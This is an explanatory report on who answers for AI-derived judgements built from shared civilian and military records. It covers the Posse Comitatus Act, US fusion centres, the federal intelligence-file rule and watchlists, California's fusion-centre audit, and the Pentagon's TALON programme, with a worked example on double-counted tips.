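# Who answers for AI judgements built from shared civilian and military data

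## How data collected for one purpose becomes a judgement made for another

Police forces, tax and welfare offices, immigration authorities, intelligence services and armies all keep records about people. Each collects them under its own mandate, the law or order that lets it gather and use data for stated purposes. Data fusion means combining records from several of these sources into one picture of a person, place or event. Software now does much of the combining, and it often produces an AI-derived judgement, which is a score, match, flag, summary or inference about a person that officials may act on. The term "AI" is used loosely here, since the software may be a large language model or a lookup that a clerk could do by hand.

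Combining records makes it harder to say who answers for the result. If an army sensor, a benefits file and a police database all feed one score, each agency can usually account for its own part, but a person harmed by the score may find that no court or inspector can make anyone answer for the whole. This is an accountability gap. Inspectors, auditors, commissions and courts in the United States, the Netherlands and Germany have investigated such cases, and have repeatedly had to ask who could explain a judgement, who could check it and who had the power to stop it.

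### Why the records sit under different laws

The rules for how an agency may obtain information generally depend on what the agency can do with it. A tax office can compel everyone to disclose their income without suspecting them of anything, partly because it can do little with the answer except collect tax. Police can put people in prison, so they usually need grounds for suspicion, and often a judge's warrant, before they search. Intelligence services work in secret and mostly against foreign targets. In the United States, Executive Order 12333 sets many of their general rules, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the National Security Agency collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies may disclose from their files on individuals. Without limits on sharing, an agency could get from another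 agency what its own law denies it. For example, detectives could read in a tax file what they would otherwise have needed a warrant to find.

The separation between soldiers and police has the longest history. *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018), a Congressional Research Service study for the US Congress, traces it through the Petition of Right of 1628, in which Parliament made Charles I accept a ban on quartering troops in private homes and on trying people under martial law in peacetime. A century and a half later, British troops policed Boston, and the colonists listed this as a grievance in the Declaration of Independence.

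The best-known law in the American tradition of keeping the military out of civilian policing is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, named after the body of helpers that a sheriff could summon. *Notes on the Posse Comitatus Act* (Zdatny, 2026), written for Vermont's legislators, explains that anyone who wilfully uses the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "to execute the laws" faces a fine, up to two years in prison, or both, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises the use. The Coast Guard has its own police powers and falls outside the Act. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* notes that the National Guard usually falls outside it too, because its members normally report to a state governor.

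Courts have found a breach of the Posse Comitatus Act where police make direct active use of military investigators, where military involvement pervades the police work, or where soldiers subject citizens to orders and compulsion. Pentagon rules accordingly bar soldiers who are helping the police from making arrests, carrying out searches, questioning witnesses, collecting evidence, and watching or following individuals and vehicles. The Congressional Research Service knows of only a handful of prosecutions under the Act and attributes compliance mostly to the military's own restraint.

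That restraint is under strain. In June 2025 President Trump sent 4,000 National Guard soldiers and 700 Marines to Los Angeles. A federal judge ruled after a trial in September that the deployment broke the Act, but the appeals court paused the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can't Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says*. In October 2026 the same appeals court held that the president's takeover of the Guard was itself probably illegal. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, explains that this ruling was based on a separate statute about when a president may call the Guard into federal service. In August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on the law, concluded that soldiers may arrest people who unlawfully entered a military zone on the southern border even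 after those people have left it. Mirasola (2026), in *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act*, objects that neither the statute nor the case law supports this, and that the reasoning would apply well beyond the border.

All of these disputes concern what troops do in person. A different and much looser rule covers what they learn.

### What soldiers may pass to the police

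That rule goes back to 1973, when about 200 members of the American Indian Movement occupied the village of Wounded Knee in South Dakota. The Army sent observers, and National Guard units supplied surveillance aircraft. Prosecutors later charged people with obstructing officers in the lawful performance of their duties, and defendants could argue that the military's help might have made the officers' work unlawful. The cases that followed left it unclear whether military authorities could even tell the police what they had learned from a reconnaissance flight.

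A US law passed in 1981, now section 271 of Title 10 of the US Code, allows the Secretary of Defense to give federal, state or local police any information collected "during the normal course of military training or operations" that may be relevant to a breach of federal or state law. In 1988 Congress added two duties. The military must take police needs for information into account, as far as practicable, when it plans training and operations. The Secretary must also ensure, as far as national security allows, that intelligence relevant to drug interdiction or other police matters reaches the right officials promptly.

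Under the Posse Comitatus rules, a soldier may not follow a suspect's truck for the sheriff, yet military planners are supposed to keep the sheriff's needs in mind when they choose the route of a training flight. Courts require that the activity mainly serve a military purpose and that any help to the police be incidental. The Congressional Research Service finds the decisions on joint work away from military bases hard to reconcile, because some courts accept any logical military connection and others demand a clear and specific one. The committee report on the 1981 law suggested that Congress did not mean to authorise the kind of intelligence work the Army had done in earlier decades to prepare for civil disturbances, such as infiltrating the groups that marched on the Pentagon in 1967.

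Section 271 does not require the military to label the information it hands over, or the police to keep the label, limit further use or delete anything. Any such limits have to come from the "other applicable law" mentioned in its first sentence. A 2016 law required the Pentagon to send several committees a yearly account of the training and operations it had used to support security at the southern border under section 271, including the information need each one met, its length and its cost. The account did not have to cover whose truck a crew had photographed or where the photograph went, and Congress set the reporting duty to expire on 31 December 2025.

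### Following one record

In an invented example, an Army drone crew on a training flight in New Mexico photographs a white pickup beside a storage shed at two in the morning. The crew logs the place, time and number plate, and notes that it had to guess the plate's last two characters because of dust.

Smugglers use sheds like this one, so the Army passes the sighting to the county sheriff, as section 271 permits. An analyst there types the plate, place and date into the sheriff's database and enters "military" as the source. The form has no box for the remark about the dust, the purpose of the flight or any condition on reuse. Overnight a program compares new entries with vehicle registrations, finds a white pickup with that plate and attaches its owner's name to the guess. Another program, which gives extra weight to military sensors, raises the owner's risk score to 71 and adds a current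 address from a benefits file. A month later a deputy stops the pickup for a broken light, sees the score and orders the driver out at gunpoint.

When the driver asks why, the deputy can point to the number, and the analyst, if anyone finds her, can point to the entry. The log with the doubtful characters is accurate, but it is still on an Army server. Nobody has lied, and perhaps nobody has broken a rule, unless the law on benefit records forbade the last step.

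How much of this anyone could reconstruct depends on the software. Many systems that officials call AI do only simple matching, in which a program applies a fixed rule such as "same surname and same date of birth". Anyone who has the rule and the records can repeat the comparison and see why it gave that result. Mistakes come from bad records or a loose rule, as with the plate in the example.

A confidence score expresses how strongly a program rates a match or a risk. Officials easily read a score of 95 as "95% likely to be true", but it may only measure how alike two faces or names are. How often a high score is wrong also depends on how many people the program searches. Even if the program wrongly matches only one stranger in 10,000, a search of a million people will return about 100 strangers.

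A language model's inferences are harder to trace to their sources. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to generate new text. Given the pickup sighting and a few other entries, it might write that the vehicle "has links to smuggling activity", a phrase that appears in none of the records. The same request may produce different wording the next day. Unless the system cites the entry behind each statement, a reader can't tell what somebody observed from what the model added.

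The model's training data is another source that gets separated from the conditions under which it was collected. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that personal data which companies gathered to target advertisements or answer searches becomes material for military surveillance once a commercial model is trained on it, and that outsiders can extract some of it just by querying the model. The paper calls for controls that follow the data itself instead of limits on computing power. Its examples of American military use of such models were mostly proposals and sales pitches, but the Pentagon contracts listed in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) include awards in mid-2025 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

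### Who has to answer

People use the word accountability for almost anything good in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it narrowly enough that people can check for it, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

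Accountability in this sense requires a particular body that examines the conduct, so publishing information is not enough. It also looks back at what the actor did, so consulting the public beforehand is not enough either. Scholars disagree over whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens thinks it should include the possibility of them, but prefers the word "consequences" so as to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. He also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence.

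By this test, the driver of the pickup has plenty of forums but no actor with an obligation to explain the score of 71. A court can question the deputy, but the deputy did not produce the score. The Pentagon's inspector general, who audits and investigates the department from within, can question the drone crew, but the crew did their job properly. The sheriff answers to the voters.

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson separates responsibility, which is having contributed to an outcome, from accountability, which is having to answer for it, and argues that the two need to go together.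 On the ordinary view, people are responsible if their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Ignorance excuses almost everyone in the pickup case, since the crew did not know about the score and the deputy did not know about the dust.

Thompson thinks this lets officials off too easily. Some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. The sheriff's database manager could have known that caveats are lost when people retype data into forms that have no box for them, even though she could not have known that this particular plate was wrong.

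He criticises the two usual responses. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" tends to suffer few consequences, and the gesture ends the search for who was responsible too early. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. His main example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 and chose not to blame individuals. The commission criticised agencies for failing to share information or pool their analysis, but did not make clear which people should have done it, so a reformer could not tell which jobs to redesign.

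Thompson proposes investigating both individual mistakes and structural faults, then making particular people responsible for monitoring the structure and getting it changed. Those people would have to answer for it if the structure failed again. He concedes the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more. His remedy also assumes that someone has the authority to appoint these overseers. That is simple enough within one department, but only Congress or the courts have authority over an army, a county sheriff and a benefits office together.

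Software may create a new kind of problem here, or only worsen the existing one. Drinkall reports a debate over a "responsibility gap", the worry that teams of humans and AI systems spread agency in ways that hide who is responsible. The problem of many hands is enough to explain the pickup, because one person wrote the matching rule and another chose the weight for military sensors. The worry is stronger for a language model's sentence about smuggling links, since no one wrote a rule that produced it, although somebody still chose to put the sentence on a deputy's screen.

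### Three safeguards

Purpose limitation is the rule that an agency may use data collected for one purpose for another only under stated conditions. In the pickup case, the Army might have sent its photograph on condition that the sheriff use it in smuggling inquiries and never for scoring drivers. The rule is weak when its exceptions are broad. Section 271 authorises the reuse of military data in broad terms, so the rule will let through most of what anyone wants to send.

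An audit trail is a log of who searched, changed or used data, when and why, that a reviewer can check later. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, under which authority, and what has happened to it since. The two are easy to confuse, but a log may show to the second when the deputy opened the driver's file without showing that some of the data in it came from the drone.

Escalation authority is the power of a named official to question a result, pass it to a higher level or stop its use. It puts into practice the veto that Bovens counts among the consequences, and its holder would be one of Thompson's overseers. Naming an official won't do much unless that person also has the underlying records, time to read them, and enough standing to refuse another agency's data.

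### One tip, counted twice

Suppose the odds that a given person is a threat are 1 to 1,000, and that a report naming someone is 20 times more likely if that person is a threat than if not. Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by 20, which makes them 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. If a second agency sends a report of the same strength and a program combining the reports treats it as independent, the program multiplies the odds by 20 again, which makes them 400 to 1,000, or about 29%.

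If both agencies heard from the same informant, the second report was certain to follow from the first whether or not the person is a threat. It therefore adds no evidence, and the right figure is still about 2%.

If a population contains 100 threats and 100,000 other people, and tips name 40% of the threats and 2% of the others, the ratio of those rates is still 20.

| What reached the program | Threats named | Others named | Share who are threats |
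|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Two independent reports | 16 | 40 | 29% |
| One tip that two agencies each passed on | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |

Agreement between independent reports is informative because they seldom flag the same harmless person by accident. Copies of a report always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence. In the last row, all 2,040 people have two reports against them, and a program that assumes the reports are independent gives each person a 29% chance of being a threat. Its users would expect about 580 threats when there are only 40. A third copy would raise each person's score to 89%.

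Even a small chance of copying can remove most of the value of a second report. With the same figures, if there is a one in ten chance that the second agency is repeating the first, the correct probability after two reports falls from 29% to about 7%. Independent false reports rarely coincide, so copying accounts for most of the harmless people with two reports.

Nothing in the file on any one of those people would show the mistake. Both reports accurately relay what the informant told the agencies. Each agency may have had a lawful purpose for collecting its report and for sharing it, and the log of searches may be complete. The multiplication would be correct if the reports were independent. An auditor who traced what became of all 2,040 people would discover that the scores run far too high, but not why, or which ones to correct. A phrase that appears in both reports might make a careful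 reader suspicious, but that clue is lost if a language model summarises them as "multiple sources". A provenance entry on each report, identifying the tip behind it, would expose the error in a particular case. Without it, an official with full authority to halt the score would see two agencies in agreement and have no reason to intervene.

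## US fusion centres: many agencies and no single supervisor

The United States has about 80 fusion centres, offices where local, state and federal agencies pool and analyse information. If two agencies pass on the same tip, both copies are quite likely to reach the same centre. States and cities set up most of the centres after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Justice Department supplied money, staff and access to federal databases. No single law created the network. A 2007 act requires DHS to support the centres and work with them, but it does not put DHS or anyone else in charge.

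### Who works there and who pays

Sena (2026), in a *Statement for the Record* for a House hearing, counts 80 fusion centres with more than 3,200 staff. Mike Sena runs the Northern California centre and is president of the National Fusion Center Association, which represents the centres. Each centre belongs to a state, county or city, and almost all are based in a police agency. Their own analysts work beside people on loan from federal agencies, fire services, health departments and private companies. Staff of the House's Republican majority surveyed the centres for the House Homeland Security Committee's *Advancing the Homeland Security Information Sharing Environment* (2017). Of the 68 that replied, 17 hosted someone from the Transportation Security Administration, 15 someone from Customs and Border Protection, and 11 someone from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

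Some centres also have National Guard members, often analysts the Guard lends to the police under a counter-drug programme. The Pentagon funds the programme, but the governor keeps command. The regular Army has been involved in this work too. In the most notorious case, a civilian Army employee at Fort Lewis, in Washington State, infiltrated an antiwar group and passed what he learned to the police.

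Each of these people answers to the agency that sent them. The centre's director can assign work but has no say over a federal officer's pay, promotion or discipline. In 2017 even DHS's own regional managers could not release a finished report written jointly with a centre. They had to send it to headquarters, which took 23 days on average. In one case it took five months, and by then the data were out of date.

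Mike German, a former FBI agent, told California legislators in March 2026 that the federal government built the fusion centre network but does not accept responsibility for making sure it operates legally (CalMatters transcript, *Joint Legislative Audit Committee*, 2026). Different laws limit what each person in a centre may collect, keep or pass on, and German argues that seating them together breaks down the separation between agencies that those laws assume.

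Funding also comes from several levels of government. House staff put the cost of the network at about $322 million in 2016. States paid 35%, cities and counties paid 25%, DHS grants covered 19%, and direct federal spending, such as on staff and computer systems, covered 16%. Each state decides how much of its DHS grant reaches a centre, and House staff said a state could pass on one dollar and still meet DHS's condition.

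### What happens to a report

Minnesota has required its fusion centre to publish a yearly report since 2023. According to the latest report (Minnesota Fusion Center, 2026), the centre had a budget of about $4.2 million in 2025, including $840,000 from two federal grants, and between seven and 13 analysts.

A suspicious-activity report usually starts when a police officer or a member of the public sees something odd, such as a man photographing a dam. An analyst at the centre compares the report with a national list of behaviours linked to planning terrorist attacks, including probing security, watching a site and acquiring materials. If the report fits, the analyst can refer it to the FBI, local police or state investigators, and share it through a national system that other agencies search.

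Minnesota's centre processed 78 of these reports in 2025. It sent 16 to the FBI and 10 to local police, and three became state case files. None concerned anyone on the terrorist watchlist. The centre had processed 582 reports in 2024. It says the number fell because it now accepts only reports that meet the national standard and files the rest as tips. State law requires a count of the tips that arrive through the state's anonymous reporting system, but the account gives no figure for tips of any kind.

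Requests for information are far more common. The centre received 1,452 in 2025 from police in Minnesota, other states and abroad, including 86 from federal agencies. An analyst handling a request can search driver and vehicle records, booking photographs, court files, probation data, insurance claims, a genealogy website and commercial services that package public and private data about individuals. The requester may get a single answer built from files that agencies and companies collected for different reasons. The centre also exchanged data in 2025 with the Army's criminal investigators and the Internal Revenue Service.

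### The federal rule on intelligence files

Part 23 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations is the main rule on what police may keep in a shared intelligence file. The Justice Department first issued it in 1980, after police in several cities built files on political activists. It applies to criminal intelligence systems funded by certain federal grants, and fusion centres such as Minnesota's have written it into their privacy policies.

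Under Part 23, an agency may enter a person in the system only on reasonable suspicion, meaning enough facts to give a trained officer a basis to believe there is a reasonable possibility that the person is involved in a definable crime. This standard is lower than probable cause, which police need for an arrest. The information must also be relevant to the crime, and the agency may not record political, religious or social views unless they relate directly to it.

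Part 23 also requires the agency to label each entry with its source, sensitivity and level of confidence, and to log who received it, when and why. The agency must review every entry within five years, destroy anything misleading, obsolete or unreliable, and tell recipients about corrections. On paper, these rules provide most of an audit trail and a good part of provenance. In the pickup example, the agency could have recorded the drone crew's doubt about the plate in the confidence label. But nobody suspected the owner of anything, so the agency should not have made the entry at all.

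Part 23 covers only information that someone has evaluated and found to meet the test, which excludes raw material that nobody has evaluated. It does not cover tips, plate-reader records, vehicle registers, criminal histories, a single agency's own case files or data from brokers. The least-checked information is therefore subject to the loosest rule, and an analyst answering one request can search all of it.

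Suspicious-activity reports are also exempt from the reasonable-suspicion requirement. Their national standard requires only behaviour "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or another crime. In *Gill v. Department of Justice* (2019), five US citizens who said they were the subjects of such reports argued that reasonable suspicion should apply. One, a photographer, had taken pictures of a painted gas tank near Boston. A federal appeals court let the looser standard stand. One provision of Minnesota's intake policy is looser still. It admits any lawfully obtained information that will further "the understanding and analysis of threats posed to Minnesota", without requiring suspicion of anyone.

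The limit on political files has mattered more since September 2025, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. He signed it two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum orders the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate and disrupt the people and groups behind political violence, and it names "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads of that violence. It does not make any of those views a crime, but an analyst deciding whether a tip about someone's angry posts deserves attention can now compare the posts with a presidential list of opinions.

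Local police help to staff the FBI's task forces. Minnesota's centre has four agents on the FBI's task force and an analyst in the FBI's Minneapolis office. An officer on a task force works under FBI rules and an FBI supervisor, and Part 23 does not govern the FBI's own files. The officer's chief may lack the clearance to know what the officer is doing. Portland, Oregon, withdrew its officers in 2005 after the FBI refused the mayor a top-secret clearance.

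### What a patrol officer learns from a watchlist match

The terrorist watchlist is a simpler case because the software only looks up a person's details in a list. Here too, the legal standard for adding someone is usually reasonable suspicion. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes what happens when a local officer gets a match.

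Say the officer stops a car and queries the driver in the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police use to find fugitives and stolen vehicles. If the driver's details resemble those of someone on the watchlist, the officer receives an alert of a potential match, with advice to call the FBI's Threat Screening Center and not to tell the driver about the list. An analyst there asks for more details and tries to determine whether the driver is the person on the list. If so, the Center notifies the local fusion centre. Officials at seven of the nine fusion centres that GAO interviewed said they then search several databases for more about the person, and they often share what they find with the FBI, DHS and state offices.

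The officer does not have to call. The Center's staff prefer not to get a call if the officer decides that the driver is someone else, because calls about every doubtful match would overwhelm them. GAO held 26 interviews with officials from 55 police bodies and fusion centres, mostly in four states. In 12 interviews, officials said that their officers did not always call when they should, and in 13 they said that not all their officers were ready to handle a match. In six, they said that officers could miss the alert among everything else on the screen.

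GAO warns that its sample does not represent the whole country, but the FBI has no better data. The FBI unit that compared samples of alerts with incoming calls closed about five years ago. Eight of the nine fusion centres do not track what officers do after an alert. GAO worries that officers may miss an alert, or overreact to one and wrongly arrest someone. The FBI objected that it could not fully measure how often officers call, but accepted GAO's recommendation to find out more.

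Still, the officer at the roadside can phone somebody who can say that the match is wrong, which the deputy who stopped the white pickup could not do.

### What outside reviewers have found

The most thorough examination of the centres is still *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in October 2012. The subcommittee's staff read all 610 reports that DHS officers at the centres had drafted for federal intelligence agencies over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS reviewers had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules that protect Americans' privacy. One cancelled draft described a leaflet that advised members of a motorcycle club to be courteous when the police stopped them. Of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS did publish, 94 had some connection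 with terrorism. The investigators found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

DHS could not tell the subcommittee how much it had spent on fusion centres, and its estimates of federal support since 2003 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The subcommittee also found that DHS had kept cancelled drafts about Americans for a year or more, and that officers who repeatedly wrote useless or possibly unlawful reports faced no reprimand. DHS's reviewers questioned and rejected bad work, as one of Bovens's forums should, but the people who produced it faced no consequences.

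DHS called the findings out of date and misleading, and some senators on the parent committee also disagreed with them. Part of the dispute is about the subcommittee's choice to read reports that DHS officers wrote for Washington, which are only one product of a fusion centre and probably not the one local police value most. The finding that the centres added little to federal counterterrorism is well supported for that period, but the evidence shows much less about whether they helped detectives solve ordinary crimes.

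Five years later the House review questioned the centres themselves. Its staff visited ten centres, met people from five more and sent a survey to 78. The staff reported significant progress since their previous review in 2013, and collected complaints about falling grants, slow federal approvals and missing security clearances. Fifty centres said that new limits on police access to Twitter and Facebook data had greatly affected their work. Most of the 24 recommendations ask for more access, staff or support, and none deals with correcting false reports. Asking centres about the federal help they get can't reveal much about their own mistakes. DHS's own assessments have the same weakness, because in 2018 DHS drew on what centres reported about themselves, including whether they had met the conditions of their grants.

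Minnesota's account for 2025 includes an internal audit of its fusion centre. The centre's privacy officer picked 219 entries at random from five years of records and judged that all complied with its privacy policy, state law and Part 23. A second employee rechecked 86 and agreed. If the sample was fair and the reviewers were strict, the true failure rate is probably below about 1.4%. But both reviewers work for the centre, and they checked whether it was entitled to hold each entry, not whether the entry was true. The centre also purged 1,869 records during the year to stay within the rules.

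The law also requires the centre to report how many investigations it helped. The centre reported 1,719, the total number of information requests, suspicious-activity reports, threat-to-life reports and watchlist alerts it processed, regardless of whether they led to any result.

### The case for sharing, and the software in use

Sena's best example comes from the Super Bowl in Santa Clara in February 2026. Days before the game, the Sacramento centre spotted a man posting online about flying a drone into the closed airspace over the stadium. He already had a conviction for doing this in 2017, when he dropped objects from the drone. Sacramento passed the lead to Sena's centre, everyone guarding the stadium learned of the threat, and police in Sacramento seized the drone. Sena is an advocate and chose this case, but it is specific, and the evidence was the man's own posts and a court record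 that anyone could check.

He argues that too little sharing is still the larger danger. Tips arrive by many routes, and no single process sorts them or spots duplicates. Several information-sharing platforms were running at once during the Super Bowl, and analysts have to enter the same data in several systems. The point is fair even for someone who worries mainly about privacy, because caveats like the drone crew's get lost in retyping.

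There is little public evidence about the tools themselves. Minnesota's law requires the centre to disclose technologies "such as artificial intelligence", and the centre's account lists two. First Alert, made by Dataminr, uses machine learning to detect breaking events in social media and other public sources. Fusus shows live public and private video feeds on one screen. Sena adds that centres and their partners rely on plate readers, facial recognition, social-media analysis and commercially available information. He opposes the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill in Congress that would restrict the buying of such data.

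The AI that centres and their spokesman acknowledge using mostly recognises things, such as a plate, a face or a burst of posts about a fire. Neither Sena nor the Minnesota account mentions a language model that summarises files or scores people. Some centres may well use one, since few states require them to disclose it, but most of the mistakes on record so far come from people writing and forwarding poor reports.

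### Do the centres get round limits on immigration enforcement?

California's Senate Bill 54, in force since January 2018, restricts state and local police from helping to enforce federal immigration law, but they may still join task forces that have some other main purpose. In *Request for an Audit of Fusion Centers in California* (2026), state senator Sabrina Cervantes argues that the centres undermine the law. She relies partly on BlueLeaks, a set of police files that hackers took from a contractor in 2020. By her account, the files show four centres working with ICE on deportations. She also writes that ICE informally asked the Orange County centre to help find immigrants' vehicles. Such help would be useful to ICE because its contract for commercial plate-reader data excludes places that opt out, such as those under SB 54.

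Johnson (2026), reporting for the news site CalMatters, describes a similar case in which ICE reportedly asked police in La Habra to run searches for it at an Orange County fusion centre. Advocates of an audit said San Francisco's police had used a centre to get round the city's ban on facial recognition.

These accounts are good evidence that ICE has tried this route, but they don't show how often a centre agreed or whether any answer broke SB 54, which still allows police to share some criminal-history information. In another of Cervantes's examples, the request went the other way, with local police asking the Northern California centre to search an ICE database. She also warns that officers without enough evidence for a warrant can ask ICE to deport a suspect instead, but she gives no case of this happening.

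The design of the centres is a stronger reason for concern than any one episode. SB 54 regulates what California's own officers do, and an ICE official with a desk and a login at a centre may not need to ask any of them for help. In 2017 the House staff had the opposite worry, that SB 54 would damage cooperation. They recommended that DHS track its effects and consider whether staff posted to centres in states with such laws were still worth their cost.

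### California's audit

In March 2026 the legislature's audit committee approved Cervantes's request by nine votes to one, with four members not voting. Carl DeMaio, a Republican member, called it a political witch hunt and asked why she had not raised privacy under President Biden. The audit covers the state-level centre and two of the five regional ones, according to the California State Auditor's *California Fusion Centers*. In late November 2026 the auditor's *Reports Coming Soon* page listed the audit as in progress, with publication expected in summer 2027.

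| What the auditor will examine | What is already public |
|---|---|
| Who admits agencies and staff, under what authority, and who supervises them | Three state agencies run the state-level centre together |
| Whether the law allows what centres collect and share, including for immigration enforcement | A civil liberties lawyer told legislators that the phrase "fusion center" appears nowhere in California's statutes |
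| Whether centres enforce standards of accuracy, and what they do after false information goes out | The Northern California centre's agreement with its members warns that shared data may be inaccurate |
| How centres prevent leaks | The 2020 hack exposed 269 gigabytes from 251 police agencies |
| Which private tools, data sets and contractors they use | Sena lists plate readers, facial recognition and bought data |
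| Who pays | The centres' money sits inside a $4 billion state grant programme, so their share is unclear |
| Whether they measure their own performance | Minnesota's centre counts the requests it handles |

Cervantes asked who selects, trains, supervises and reviews each person with access, and who investigates if that person breaks the rules. She asked separately under what authority National Guard members serve in the centres and who makes sure they stay within the law. The auditor kept the question about the Guard in its scope, but for federal staff it promised answers only "to the extent possible".

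Grant Parks, the state auditor, explained why at the March hearing, which none of the agencies concerned attended. His office has no jurisdiction over the federal government or its intelligence data. The centres may also refuse to show his staff what they hold because the auditors lack security clearances, and the law may forbid him to publish some of what he does see. He expected lawyers on both sides to spend some time on these issues. The audit may therefore make it fairly clear who supervises a highway patrol analyst, but much less clear who supervises a DHS officer in the same centre.

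Cervantes asked how a centre purges false information from its own systems and withdraws or corrects it across the network. The auditor will look at whether the centres' processes keep misleading information from going out, and what they do when it goes out anyway. Part 23 already requires agencies to tell recipients about corrections, but only for the files it covers. Cervantes writes that the Northern California centre sent warnings about the 2020 racial justice protests to more than 14,000 officers without any specific threat information. Recalling a bulletin like that would mean reaching everyone who had read it or copied a line of it into another file.

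German told the hearing that the same centre requires member agencies to acknowledge that nobody vouches for the accuracy of the shared data. Such disclaimers are common in data-sharing agreements and do not prove that the data are bad, but they shift the risk to the officer relying on an entry, who is usually the person least able to check it.

Parks's office has more power over systems that belong to the state alone. *‘High-ranking’ officer illegally snooped on officials with California police network* (Duara, 2026) describes an investigation that the office published in October 2026, after a whistleblower reported a senior officer's searches on the statewide police network. Investigators found that he had looked up a deputy district attorney, a county supervisor, six of his employees, family members and 65 vehicles advertised for sale. His agency took what the auditor called "appropriate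 personnel action", and a local prosecutor declined to bring charges. The auditor would not name the agency because doing so could have identified the officer.

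## Armies that collected data on their own citizens: TALON and the Dutch LIMC

Long before the Army employee infiltrated an antiwar group near Fort Lewis, the US Army ran a domestic intelligence programme during the Vietnam War called CONUS Intel, after the military abbreviation for the continental United States. Plainclothes soldiers attended marches and campus meetings, and the Army kept their reports in paper files and in a computer data bank at Fort Holabird, Maryland. The official reason was that commanders needed warning of riots their troops might have to put down. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, exposed the programme in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church later estimated that the Army had kept files on about 100,000 Americans.

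The courts gave those people no remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that activists could not sue merely because the surveillance discouraged them from speaking out, and had to show a specific harm. The lasting limits came from the Pentagon, which issued Directive 5200.27 in 1971 and revised it in 1980. Under the directive, military offices may gather information on civilians only where it is essential to a military task, such as protecting a base. They may not gather it just because someone opposes government policy, and they may not send staff to meetings to collect it. They need specific authorisation to infiltrate a civilian organisation. They must destroy the information within 90 days unless the law requires them to keep it or the Secretary of Defense's criteria allow them to.

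### Suspicious activity near military bases

In 2001 Air Force investigators designed a form for a kind of neighbourhood watch around their bases, the Threat and Local Observation Notice, or TALON. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, extended it to the whole department in May 2003. Soldiers and members of the public could report bomb threats, people watching a base, strangers asking odd questions and "any other suspicious activity" that might be connected to terrorism. The aim was to collect unchecked reports quickly and let analysts look for patterns in them.

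The reports went to the Counterintelligence Field Activity (CIFA), an office the Pentagon had created in 2002 to protect itself against spies and terrorists. CIFA counted as both a counterintelligence and a law enforcement body, and part of its job was to combine police information from inside the United States with foreign intelligence. Its size and budget were classified, according to *No Real Threat*, a critical account by the civil liberties group ACLU.

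In December 2005 NBC News obtained a 400-page Pentagon document that listed more than 1,500 "suspicious incidents" over ten months. One of the listed threats was a small group in Lake Worth, Florida, that planned to protest against military recruiting in high schools. Two days after the broadcast the Pentagon announced a review, as its news service reported in *DoD Orders Review of Anti-Threat Intel-Gathering System* (2005). Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo of California asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

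### What the auditors found in the database

The Department of Defense Inspector General reviewed the programme in *The Threat and Local Observation Notice (TALON) Report Program* (2007). CIFA's database, Cornerstone, held about 13,000 TALON reports. Between 2 December 2005 and 18 January 2006, CIFA deleted 1,131 reports it decided did not belong there, and an auditor read all the deleted reports. In this count, a "US person" could be an organisation or a company as well as an individual.

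| Subject of the deleted reports | Reports | Reports identifying US persons | US persons identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests and demonstrations | 263 | 92 | 142 |
| Other events in the United States | 751 | 242 | 429 |
| Events abroad | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,131 | 334 | 571 |

Of the 142 US persons in the protest reports, 104 were organisations and 38 were individuals. CIFA had counted 186 protest reports, fewer than the auditors, partly because its staff looked for the words "protest" and "demonstration", while the auditors read each report and also counted vandalism at recruiting offices. CIFA also treated any name as US person information, even a witness's, whereas the auditors left out witnesses, sources and officials doing their jobs.

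These figures cannot be scaled up to the whole database, because CIFA had chosen the 1,131 reports for removal. It had deleted 5,231 reports by April 2007, but the auditors did not analyse the later batches, so 571 is a minimum.

The inspector general concluded that CIFA had gathered the reports lawfully. They came from worried citizens, soldiers and police and served to protect bases and recruiters, which Directive 5200.27 permits. The auditors found no sign that CIFA was trying to monitor political speech. But CIFA had broken the directive's 90-day limit on keeping data, because before December 2005 it had not destroyed any reports or removed any names.

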